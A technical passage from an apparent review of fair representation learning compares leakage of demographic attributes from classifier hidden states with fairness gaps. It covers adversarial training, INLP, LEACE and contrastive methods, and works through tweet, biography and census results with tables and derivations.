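The attacker is itself a classifier built on the hidden states, and its accuracy of 84.33% gives it a parity gap of 2 × 84.33 − 100 = 68.7 points. Anyone with access to the hidden states could therefore discriminate between the dialects at least that strongly, and possibly more, since the measured score is not a strict limit. The sentiment classifier does not discriminate that strongly.

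Madras and colleagues considered the case in which a company sells representations to buyers who may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. They tested it on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained encoders for one purpose, froze them, and trained ordinary classifiers on top to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. For each classifier, they added the age groups' difference in false positive rate to their difference in false negative rate.

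This sum averaged 0.261 over the ten tasks for classifiers trained directly on the records. It averaged 0.249 with an encoder whose adversary received only the original classifier's output and the true label, and 0.158 with one whose adversary received the hidden state. Making the output less revealing hardly helped when someone used the hidden state for another task.

### Recalculating leakage from the gaps

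Han and colleagues did not report the demographic parity gap, but it follows from their other figures. Half of the test tweets in each dialect are truly happy. Taking "happy" as the positive label, the share of a group that the classifier labels happy is therefore

½ TPR + ½ (1 − TNR)

After training on the skewed tweets, a classifier should label AAE tweets happy too often. That gives AAE the higher true positive rate and the lower true negative rate, so both gaps push the groups' shares apart:

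parity gap = ½ (TPR gap + TNR gap)

label leakage = 50% + ¼ (TPR gap + TNR gap)

For the standard model, a quarter of the summed gaps (31.81 + 48.41) is 20.06, which gives a label leakage of 70.06%. Han and colleagues measured 70.09% from the logits. If one dialect had done better on both rates, the gaps would have partly cancelled and the label leakage would have been only 54.15%, so the match supports the assumption that the gaps add up.

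The next table repeats the calculation for the other models. Its second column gives the largest parity gap that the hidden state would allow if no attacker could do better than the linear one.

| Model | Parity gap (points) | Limit from hidden state (points) | Label leakage, calculated (%) | Logit leakage, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMoji, no further training | 9.2 | 84.1 | 54.62 | 86.93 |
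| Standard training | 40.1 | 71.1 | 70.06 | 70.09 |
| INLP | 32.9 | 33.3 | 66.46 | 66.19 |
| One adversary | 20.8 | 68.7 | 60.39 | 61.48 |
| Three adversaries | 21.9 | 70.6 | 60.95 | 63.23 |
| Differentiated ensemble | 16.6 | 69.0 | 58.29 | 61.09 |

In the training data, the share of happy tweets differs between the dialects by 60 percentage points. The standard classifier reproduces two-thirds of that difference on test data where the difference should be zero. With one adversary, the classifier reproduces about a third of it.

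INLP's output leakage is close to its upper limit, because a linear attacker can extract little more dialect information from its hidden states than the sentiment decision already reveals. The adversarial models' output leakage is far below their limits, because their hidden states contain a lot of dialect information that the final layer mostly ignores. This explains how INLP can have the lowest hidden-state leakage of the six models but larger gaps than the adversarial models.

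INLP's calculated label leakage is also slightly higher than its measured logit leakage. The best attacker on the logits would do at least as well as one that copies the label, so the trained attacker underestimated the leakage by about 0.3 points.

In the adversarial models, the logits leak between 1.1 and 2.8 points more than the labels. Measured logit leakage varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the smallest difference could be chance. The largest is less likely to be, because averaging ten runs reduces the error to less than a point. The logits could reveal more because the cut-off that best separates the dialects need not be the one that separates happy from sad. Also, if the final layer gives one logit per class, raising both by the same amount leaves the label unchanged, but an attacker could still use the change.

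Shen and colleagues' results allow a rougher check on the same kind of tweets. They report a single root-mean-square gap over the two classes, which gives only a range for the label leakage, again assuming that the gaps add together. For contrastive training, the gap of 13.92 points implies label leakage between 54.9% and 57.0%, and the logits leaked 55.32%. For standard training, the range is 64.2% to 70.1%, and the logits leaked 70.96%.

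When a classifier's two gaps point the same way, 50% plus a quarter of their sum is still a leakage figure, but for an attacker that also knows the true label. Madras and colleagues proved that how well such an attacker can do sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps. Ordinary leakage from a binary label captures both gaps in full only if they add up rather than cancel.

### Scores can reveal more than labels

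The formula fails for DeepMoji used without further training. The model's small gaps imply a label leakage of 54.62%, or 54.36% if the gaps are in the same direction, but the measured output leakage is 86.93%.

DeepMoji has 64 possible outputs, one per emoji. Han and colleagues merged these labels into happy and sad to calculate accuracy and the gaps. They define output leakage on the logits but do not state whether the attacker received all 64 scores or a merged version. The attacker can't have used only the merged label, because 86.93% is impossible to reach from it on these test tweets. Two merged scores could in principle reveal that much, but the 64 original scores are a more likely explanation. Speakers of the two dialects may use different emojis for the same mood, and merging would hide this.

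On this reading, the gaps in that row are measured on a happy-or-sad decision, and the output leakage is measured on a detailed emoji profile. Both measurements can be correct without showing that a fair decision leaks dialect. This difference doesn't affect the hidden-state figure of 92.07%.

Aalmoes and colleagues set out to compare labels and scores in attribute inference attacks, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to guess a characteristic such as a person's race or sex. Their models made binary predictions, such as whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 or whether a patient would use a lot of medical care. One attack used only the predicted label, and the other used the probability behind it. The figures are balanced accuracies, so chance is 50%.

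| Model and attribute | Attack on the label | Attack on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 56% | 61% |
| Income, sex | 58% | 68% |
| Medical care, race | 53% | 60% |
| Medical care, sex | 55% | 62% |

For income and sex, the label attack implies a parity gap of about 16 points. An auditor who converted the probability attack's 68% into a parity gap would get 36 points. But on data about criminal reoffending, both attacks reached 62% for race and 57% for sex.

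The probability attack works this well only with a suitable cut-off. White people make up 90% of the census data, so an attacker that guesses the more likely group will guess "white" for almost everyone. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the attack on race achieved a balanced accuracy of 50%, and an auditor would have concluded that the model revealed nothing about race. Aalmoes and colleagues raised the balanced accuracy to 61% by choosing the cut-off that best balanced the attacker's true and false positives.

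### Unequal base rates

Output leakage tracks the gaps in the tweet experiment because the test data are balanced. In the earlier CV example, the data are not balanced, since 80% of men and 20% of women are truly positive. A perfect classifier has no TPR or TNR gap on such data, but its labels predict gender with 80% accuracy, as the true labels do.

In a real case, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on the occupation biographies to tell nurses from surgeons, two occupations with very different shares of women. With contrastive training, the classifier was right for 94.56% of people, and the gap was only 4.88 points. Yet an attacker could predict gender with 85.61% accuracy from either the logits or the hidden state, so the hidden state apparently revealed little about gender beyond the likely occupation. On the balanced tweets, the same method had brought both kinds of leakage to about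 55%.

Reducing leakage further in such a case means making mistakes. If a share p of a group is truly positive and the classifier labels a share q positive, it must get at least |p − q| of the group wrong. Zhao and Gordon add this up over both groups and show that

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − parity gap

For two equally large groups, halving both sides gives a rule in terms of leakage:

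overall error rate ≥ dataset leakage − label leakage

In the example, dataset leakage is 80%. For each point that leakage from the predicted labels falls below 80%, the classifier loses at least one point of accuracy, and a classifier whose labels leak nothing must be wrong about at least 30% of people.

Zhao and Gordon observed the loss of accuracy on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. Their strongest adversary reduced the parity gap from 18.9 to 2.8 points, while the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. The difference between the error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 to 11.2 points. At that parity gap, the formula requires a sum of at least 16.9%, so much of the error had other causes.

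### Attribute inference under equalised odds

Equalised odds allows a classifier to reflect differences in base rates, so it can't hide the group completely. The parity gap is then the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), where FPR is the false positive rate. For a classifier that does better than guessing,

label leakage = ½ + ½ × (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

In the 80/20 example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups satisfies equalised odds, but an attacker can infer the group from its predicted labels with 74% accuracy. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that, under equalised odds, such an attack does no better than guessing only when the base rates are equal or the predictions are independent of the true labels.

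How much this matters depends on the data. In three of the datasets that Aalmoes and colleagues used, the base rates differed by 5 to 27 points. Under equalised odds, even a perfect classifier's labels would reveal race or sex with 52.5% to 63.5% accuracy. That is much less than in the 80/20 example, though the probabilities could reveal more.

Equalised odds may offer more protection against attacks that infer the make-up of a model's training data, such as the share of women in it. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) derives limits on these attacks for models close to equalised odds. The limits give little information about whether someone can infer one person's gender.

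Aalmoes and colleagues conclude that group fairness and attribute privacy are aligned. Their proof for demographic parity supports this if the outsider sees only labels. An earlier audit, *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), found that the effect of fairness methods on attribute inference varied greatly with the proportions of the groups in the data. Neither study tested attacks on hidden states.

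Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, attacked both the outputs and the hidden states of a model that predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They trained the model on data with a 9:1 imbalance between groups, then applied a fairness method that blends training examples, which reduced a measure of unequal error rates from 21.7 to 5.6. An attacker who saw only the output scores could predict gender with 56.5% accuracy before the change and 47.5% after it, which is close to guessing. An attacker who saw the hidden state could predict it with 83.4% accuracy before and 82.9% after. The tweet classifiers show the same pattern, although this model uses photographs and a fairness method without an adversary.

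Tian and colleagues also found that attacks on outputs became more successful again when the attacker was trained on a model's scores from both before and after a fairness fix. The fix shifts the scores of different groups in different ways, so the change is a clue to a person's group. This attack requires no access to the hidden states, and a company that tests only its new model for output leakage would miss the risk.

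## Whether low leakage goes with small gaps: eight training methods compared

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trained classifiers in eight ways and found almost no correlation between hidden-state leakage and gaps in true positive rates. This result raises doubts about trying to make a classifier fair by removing the protected attribute from its hidden state, as many developers do. The tweet classifiers of Han and colleagues raise similar doubts, since adversarial training narrowed their gaps while dialect stayed easy to recover.

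### What each method optimises

Shen and colleagues used the dialect-skewed tweets, with a balanced test set, and the biographies, with their 28 occupations. As in Han and colleagues' experiments, the trainable layers sit on top of a frozen encoder. The encoder is DeepMoji for tweets and BERT, a language model, for biographies. Shen and colleagues ran each method five times and measured leakage by training a small nonlinear network to predict the demographic attribute from the last hidden state.

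Standard training minimises only the task loss. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and an ensemble of three differentiated adversaries, both used in the tweet experiments, are meant to remove the demographic attribute.

Contrastive training also tries to remove it. For text i with hidden state hᵢ, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss is

loss(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(hᵢ·hₚ/τ) / Σ_q exp(hᵢ·h_q/τ) ]

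Here p runs over a chosen set P(i) of similar texts, q runs over all the other texts in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is low when text i lies close to the texts in P(i) and far from the rest. The classifier uses it twice, once with P(i) as the texts of the same class and once, with the sign reversed, as the texts of the same group:

total = task loss + α × (contrastive loss by class) − β × (contrastive loss by group)

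Because of the minus sign, training favors hidden states that mix the groups. The parity version mixes them across all texts, while the opportunity version mixes them only among texts with the same true label.

FairBatch and EO-GLB aim to reduce the gaps without acting on the hidden state. FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group, and EO-GLB penalises differences in task loss between groups. The gated model receives the person's group as an extra input instead of having that information removed, and balanced training makes it less likely to use the group as a shortcut.

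The table gives average results in percent. The fairness score is 100 minus the root-mean-square gap, so a score of 90 means a gap of 10 points.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
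| Adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gated | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, parity | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, opportunity | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

The gated model leaks dialect perfectly because its hidden state includes the group label it is given. Its fairness score on tweets is still 90.1, half a point below the best, and its accuracy is the highest. Contrastive training for parity leaks far less than any other method, at 54.2%, but four methods with leakage of 78.8% or more have smaller gaps. On the biographies, contrastive training for parity has the lowest leakage but the largest gap, slightly larger than that of standard training.

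Shen and colleagues report a correlation between low leakage and small gaps of 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. A value of 1 would mean that methods with less leakage reliably had smaller gaps. The negative value means that on the biographies they tended to have larger gaps.

On the biographies, even a perfect classifier would leak gender, because men and women tend to hold different jobs. Guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation is right 62.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "man".

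Contrastive training may also have done badly there because of the number of occupations. Shen and colleagues found that it had one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness when they cut the task to two occupations, but the worst with eight. The negative correlation may therefore reflect a weakness of this method more than any harm from low leakage.

### Distance to the optimum

To combine accuracy and fairness, Shen and colleagues use the distance to the optimum (DTO). They treat the two scores as coordinates and measure the straight-line distance to a perfect classifier at (100, 100):

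DTO = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²]

For standard training on tweets, this formula, which does not include leakage, gives √(27.7² + 38.8²) = 47.7. Lower is better, and the gated model has the lowest value on both datasets (25.8 and 18.9).

The score depends on an unstated judgement about how much fairness is worth. For the gated tweet classifier, one more point of accuracy would reduce the distance by about 0.9, but one more point of fairness would reduce it by only 0.4, because accuracy is further from 100. A classifier that guesses at random has an accuracy of 50% and no gap, so its distance is 50, which is only slightly worse than the distance for standard training.

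The reference point also varies between studies. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) measured the distance to the best accuracy and best fairness that any of the compared models reached. With that reference point, the same standard classifier scores 31.0 instead of 47.7. They also ran into the problem with guessing in one setting on the tweets, where choosing the version with the best distance during training gave a classifier with a fairness score of 99.5 and an accuracy of 50.4%.

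### One hidden state, very different gaps

Extending the earlier example of a hidden state with one coordinate for sentiment and one for dialect shows how far leakage and gaps can diverge. The first coordinate, s, is +1 if a tweet looks happy and −1 if it looks sad, and it is right for 80% of tweets of each sentiment in both dialects. The second, a, is +1 for African American English and −1 for Standard American English. The final layer computes s + k × a and labels the tweet happy if the result is positive.

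With k = 0, the layer uses only s. Both dialects have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so both gaps are zero. With k = 2, the dialect always outweighs the sentiment, so every tweet in African American English gets the label "happy", every other tweet gets "sad", and both gaps are 100 points. The gaps depend on k, but the attacker is given only the hidden state, which contains a directly, so leakage is 100% in both cases.

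Sometimes the attribute helps close a gap. Suppose the encoder makes tweets in African American English look happier than they are, so that the first coordinate is s + 2a. That coordinate is 3 or 1 for African American English and −1 or −3 for the other dialect, so no useful cut-off treats the dialects equally. A final layer that also has a can subtract 2a and recover s. The gated model can make such corrections, but only if it is given each writer's group.

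A classifier that has the attribute does not necessarily use it well. Leteno and colleagues trained gated models on the biographies with a newer encoder built on the language model Mistral. The gated models' fairness score was 83.5 without balanced training, worse than the 86.1 of standard training, and 92.7 with balanced training. Leakage was about 100% in both cases.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of people who might build a classifier on a given representation: one who wants to discriminate, one who cares only about accuracy, and one who wants a fair and accurate classifier. Adding information to the representation can give the person who wants to discriminate and the person who wants fairness more options, never fewer. Lechner and colleagues proved that when the builder cares only about accuracy, deleting the same feature can make the classifier fairer or less fair, depending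 on the other features.

### How much the correlations prove

To calculate the correlations, Shen and colleagues sorted the eight methods into five groups, fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the results of the five runs, and drew 20,000 artificial points from each group. This gives each group equal weight, but the extra points add no evidence about other methods, so the calculation looks more precise than it is.

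Correlating the eight averages directly gives 0.10 for the tweets and −0.58 for the biographies. Leaving out standard training changes the tweet correlation to −0.22, and leaving out the two contrastive methods changes the biography correlation to +0.34. With only eight methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The data are compatible with either a fairly strong relationship or none.

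Leakage also varies little between methods. On the tweets, every value except one is above 78%. At 78.8%, the ceiling from the previous section would still allow a demographic parity gap of 57.6 points, so differences among such high values are of little use for predicting the gaps. Shen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by DTO, which favours small gaps and ignores leakage. This makes the gaps more alike than they would otherwise be.

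The one low value, 54.2%, may be too low. It limits the parity gap to 2 × 54.2 − 100 = 8.4 points, whereas the root-mean-square gap of the same classifier is 11.9. If the two class gaps point the same way, as they seemed to in Han and colleagues' models, they add up to twice the parity gap, or at most 16.8 points. A root-mean-square gap of 11.9 is then possible only if one class has the whole 16.8 points and the other has none:

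√[(16.8² + 0²) / 2] = 11.9

If one class gap were three times the other, roughly as in Han and colleagues' best adversarial model, the parity gap would be 10.6 points and the best possible attacker would reach at least 55.3% accuracy. So the trained attacker probably failed to recover some information, unless the two class gaps partly cancel. Its shortfall is small, and sampling error could explain part of it.

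A likely reason is that the attackers seem to have been trained on the skewed tweets, where they could infer dialect from sentiment instead of learning other cues. Shen and colleagues call their leakage figures lower bounds. They tested how much the attacker's design matters, but only on the standard classifiers. On tweets, a linear attacker reached 84.8% and eight nonlinear ones reached between 87.0% and 87.9%. Their results might differ more on a hidden state trained to conceal dialect.

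*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows how much the choice of test data can change the result. It describes an auditor testing one language model for gender information with the same kind of attacker on different texts. The score is the AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC is 1.0 on sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she", 0.70 on a realistic collection in which most sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a small sample with fewer such mentions. An auditor who saw only the last result could easily take it as proof that the model contains no gender information.

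The frozen encoders may limit the conclusion too, since Shen and colleagues acknowledge that training the encoder as well might remove more bias.

None of these objections applies to the gated model. It certainly leaks the attribute, yet its gaps are small, which shows that a classifier can be fair without hiding the attribute. It is harder to tell whether lowering leakage tends to narrow gaps, because only eight methods were compared and most of them leak heavily.

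### Changing leakage within one method

Varying the strength of a single method removes some of the differences that complicate the comparison. Leteno and colleagues first trained a network to predict the attribute. They then trained the task classifier with a penalty on any statistical dependence between its hidden state and that network's hidden state. Raising the weight of the penalty on the biographies gave these results:

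| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 77.7 |

The fairness score first rose by 1.8 points with little change in leakage, then fell by 1.1 points as leakage dropped another 19 points. On the tweets, a weight of 1 gave a fairness score of 91.4, higher than that of any of the eight methods, with leakage of 86.9%. When the penalty was applied to the logits instead, leakage fell to 64.5%, but the fairness score also fell, to 70.2.

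Other studies of text found that reducing leakage and improving fairness support each other. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) introduced a method that lowered a nonlinear attacker's accuracy on the biographies to near 53.9%, the score it would get by always guessing the more common gender. The method also had better fairness scores than INLP, but it reduced accuracy on the occupation task. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) combined an adversary with random noise designed to protect individuals' privacy. On four text datasets, this drastically reduced leakage and improved privacy and fairness together. The first result matters because Shen and colleagues have almost no data on leakage near chance.

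Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, compared many more levels of leakage in systems that recommend films. They used viewing data from about 6,000 people and artificial datasets in which they could set how much the tastes of two groups overlapped. One attacker tried to predict a user's gender or age group from the user's hidden state. Others used only the user's 40 recommendations. The simplest of these looked up the share of each film's viewers who came from the smaller group and took the median over the list.

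Methods that removed demographic information made the recommendations more alike across groups. But the AUC for the recommendations approached 0.5 while the hidden-state AUC was still about 0.6. Removing more information at that point could reduce quality without making the recommendations fairer. Models with the same hidden-state AUC could also differ substantially in their recommendations. On artificial data with similar tastes, one method matched another's recommendations although its hidden-state AUC was about 0.04 worse. On the film data, the comparison was reversed. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that hidden-state leakage is at best an upper limit and a poor way to rank models.

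Their low scores for recommendations call for some caution because the neural attacker often failed to beat an AUC of 0.5 in simple tests where a median or average could reach about 0.6. The attacker may therefore have missed some demographic differences in the lists, and others may lie below the top 40. This weakens the claim that the recommendations were fair at that point, but measures that compare the lists directly, without an attacker, also showed the differences between models.

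Vassøy and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of perfectly hidden demographics are artefacts. A system that serves only people in its training data can learn to hide their gender and still reveal the gender of a new user. The researchers tested only on new users, and their best model did not get leakage below about 0.6.

### What a fair representation can guarantee

Zero leakage guarantees demographic parity on the same population, as shown earlier, but when leakage is high, parity may or may not hold. The guarantee is most valuable when the people who prepare the data do not control the decision. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, give the example of a credit bureau that supplies data to a bank under a regulator's supervision. If the bureau removes the attribute successfully, the regulator does not have to inspect every model the bank trains.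 They warn that a company interested only in accuracy could make a representation look fair by testing it with a weak attacker.

Even when leakage is near zero, a classifier can flag one group at many times the rate of another. McNamara and colleagues proved that the limit on the ratio between these rates depends on the most revealing hidden state, not on average leakage. Suppose two groups are equally large and 1% of texts contain wording that comes from group 1 in 95% of cases, while the rest reveal almost nothing. The best attacker would guess the group correctly only 50.9% of the time. But a classifier that flags exactly those texts would flag 1.9% of group 1 and 0.1% of group 0, a ratio of 19 to 1. This is a serious possibility for rare labels such as "abusive".

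When base rates differ between groups, removing the attribute can create gaps in error rates. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* using a method that did remove the attribute, unlike most of those they tried. They compared making hidden states alike across groups overall with making them alike across groups only among people with the same true label. The table shows results for two census datasets, with gaps in points. A score of 0.5 is chance level for both the attacker and the task.

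| Data and training | Attacker's score | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard | 0.93 | 40 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Adult, alike overall | 0.58 | 4 | 40 | 0.79 |
| Adult, alike within each class | 0.62 | 17 | 8 | 0.86 |
| Dutch, standard | 0.77 | 30 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Dutch, alike overall | 0.52 | 1 | 31 | 0.71 |
| Dutch, alike within each class | 0.68 | 27 | 3 | 0.89 |

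On the Dutch data, removing the attribute overall almost eliminated the parity gap but increased the equalised odds gap sixfold. Removing it within each class left much more leakage but produced the smallest odds gap. On data about crime in US communities, however, removing it within each class raised the odds gap from 20 to 28 points. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier removal methods showed benefits because those methods did not fully remove the attribute.

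The within-class version is also more robust to changes in base rates. If people with the same label and group still write in the same way, the groups' hidden states stay alike within each class, whereas overall parity can disappear. However, the within-class version can erase real differences inside a class, for instance if one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease.

Achieving both versions at once is no solution, because the conflict between parity and equalised odds at unequal base rates extends to hidden states. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show why with a short identity. Let δ be the difference between the distributions of hidden states in groups a and b, and δ₁ and δ₀ the same difference among truly positive and truly negative people. Let ω be the difference between positive and negative people in group b, and p the base rate. Then

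δ = p_a δ₁ + (1 − p_a) δ₀ + (p_a − p_b) ω

If the groups are alike both overall and within each class, the three δ terms are zero, which leaves (p_a − p_b) ω = 0. If the base rates differ, ω must also be zero, so the hidden state cannot distinguish people in the positive class from those in the negative class. Partial removal of demographic information can keep some predictive signal, but the tradeoff worsens as the difference in base rates grows.

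A representation meant for several tasks faces a further obstacle. Lechner and colleagues showed that when two different tasks involve the same population and at least one has unequal base rates, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both and also guarantee equalised odds for every classifier built on it. A perfect classifier for one task could also be used for the other, where it would have to satisfy equalised odds too. A bank and an employer that both need accurate decisions therefore cannot rely on the same cleaned data to guarantee equalised odds.

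In some applications, good results for everyone matter more than equal rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) wrote *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* with medical diagnosis in mind. They call removal of group information effective if it eliminates information that standard training would keep, and harmless if it loses nothing useful for the test data. They proved that removal cannot be both when training and test data follow the same distribution. They argue that standard training keeps group information only if it helps with the task, and in that case information that helps in training also helps in testing.

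That assumption fails for real tweet classifiers. Elazar and Goldberg found that race leaked from a sentiment classifier even when race did not help predict sentiment in the training data. In such a case, removing the information about race could be both effective and harmless. The practical conclusion still holds, because discarding information cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on data like the training data.

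Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal on five collections of medical images. When training and test data matched, removal either left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups. They then biased the training images and tested on unaltered ones. Removal helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias affected how a disease looked in that group and the group was easy to recognise from the images. Where the group was hard to recognise, removal lowered accuracy for both groups.

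Shen and colleagues' results fit this distinction between matched and shifted data. The tweets have a skewed training set and a balanced test set, and all seven alternatives to standard training raised accuracy on them, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The biographies have the same mix of people in training and testing, and only the gated model, which does not remove demographic information, raised accuracy on them. The other six methods left accuracy unchanged or reduced it by up to 0.6 points.

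## Removing gender linearly from biographies, and what other attackers still find

Two of the tweet studies used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Afterwards, an attacker recovered the dialect with 66.6% accuracy in Han and colleagues' study and 86.7% in Shen and colleagues'. INLP removes only what a linear attacker can use. Such an attacker multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Nonlinear attackers may still find the attribute, so a leakage figure after erasure means little without a description of the attacker.

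### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* to clean the vectors of an encoder after its training has ended. To remove gender, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from each text's vector x. With w for the list of its weights, the prediction depends on x only through the weighted sum w·x.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along w, which gives x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. The sum w·x′ is zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer tell anyone apart. The vectors with a sum of zero make up the classifier's nullspace.
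3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the larger group.
4. Keep the encoder fixed and refit the final layer, which predicts the occupation, on the cleaned vectors.

For example, if w is (1, 1) and x is (3, 1), the weighted sum is 4 and w·w is 2. Subtracting (4/2) × (1, 1) from x leaves (1, −1), whose weighted sum is zero.

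One round of removal is rarely enough, because many directions carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors. After they removed ten directions learned by INLP, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 54.4% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", accuracy was 80.7%.

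For the biographies, they trained each gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. A classifier may be able to detect gender among nurses even when it can't across the whole dataset, and true positive rates are also calculated within an occupation. The table lists accuracy in percent and root-mean-square (RMS) gaps in points.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
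|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2 | 80.1 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1 | 73.0 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 18.4 | 9.5 |

The gaps shrank by 39% to 52%, but with BERT the classifier lost almost 6 points of accuracy. Removing linear gender information from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors took 300 rounds, and each round removes a direction that may also carry information about occupations.

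### Equal averages

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact condition for linear erasure and a formula that meets it in one step. They define the condition using loss instead of accuracy. The vectors "linearly guard" gender if no linear predictor, which computes scores b + Wx from a vector x, has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, such as "46% likely to be a woman" for everyone. This must hold for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The log loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, is convex.

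Belrose and colleagues proved that vectors linearly guard gender if and only if men and women have the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a constant prediction then does at least as well as any linear predictor. The loss is convex, so replacing each person's vector with the average for their gender can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss, and when the two averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score.

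For the other direction, start from the constant prediction p, the share of women, with all weights at zero. The slope of the log loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men)

where μ is a group's average vector. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step towards the difference lowers the loss. So a linear predictor beats the constant.

Many changes would make the averages equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance, among all linear transformations with an added constant. For two groups, the general formula reduces to

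r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The fraction estimates how far x lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from x.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, both with an overall average of zero. Only the first differs between men and women on average, but the two are correlated, and the best linear guess at the first from the second is half the second. Setting the first number to zero would equalise the averages and turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). LEACE replaces the first number with the guess, which gives (2, 4). This also equalises the averages, because the second number has the same average in both groups, but it moves the vector by 1 instead of 3.

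With two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's representations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions and still left a linear classifier above chance, while LEACE removed only 17 directions. The guarantee applies to the data LEACE uses to compute the groups' averages. On new texts, these averages are only approximately equal, but they get closer with more data.

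### Before and after refitting

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies. Afterward, a logistic regression (a linear classifier trained on log loss) predicted gender no better than chance. They then measured how well a linear classifier predicted occupation from the modified vectors.

| Vectors and occupation classifier | Accuracy (%) | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
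| Original vectors | 79.3 | 19.8 |
| Erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3 | 8.4 |
| Erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1 | 15.8 |

The paper first says the classifier in the middle row was fitted to the erased vectors, but then reports refitting as a separate step with different results. The middle row therefore most likely comes from the classifier trained on the original vectors. If so, erasure cut the gap by 11.4 points, and refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points but brought back 7.4 points of the gap.

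Linear attackers do equally badly in the last two rows because the vectors are the same, but the new classifier's gap is almost twice the old one's. The old classifier learned its weights when gender was available. A plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that erasure disabled whatever part of those weights relied on gender, while a new classifier can learn to use other differences between men and women that remain within each occupation.

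Erasure can even create such differences. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. One number in the vector is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and another is 1 for women and 0 for men. LEACE makes the second number constant. The first averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so LEACE also lowers it by 0.3 for every woman and raises it by 0.3 for every man. Female nurses end up at 0.7 and male nurses at 1.3, although both started at 1. With noisier data, a cut-off at 0.5 would miss more female nurses than male ones.

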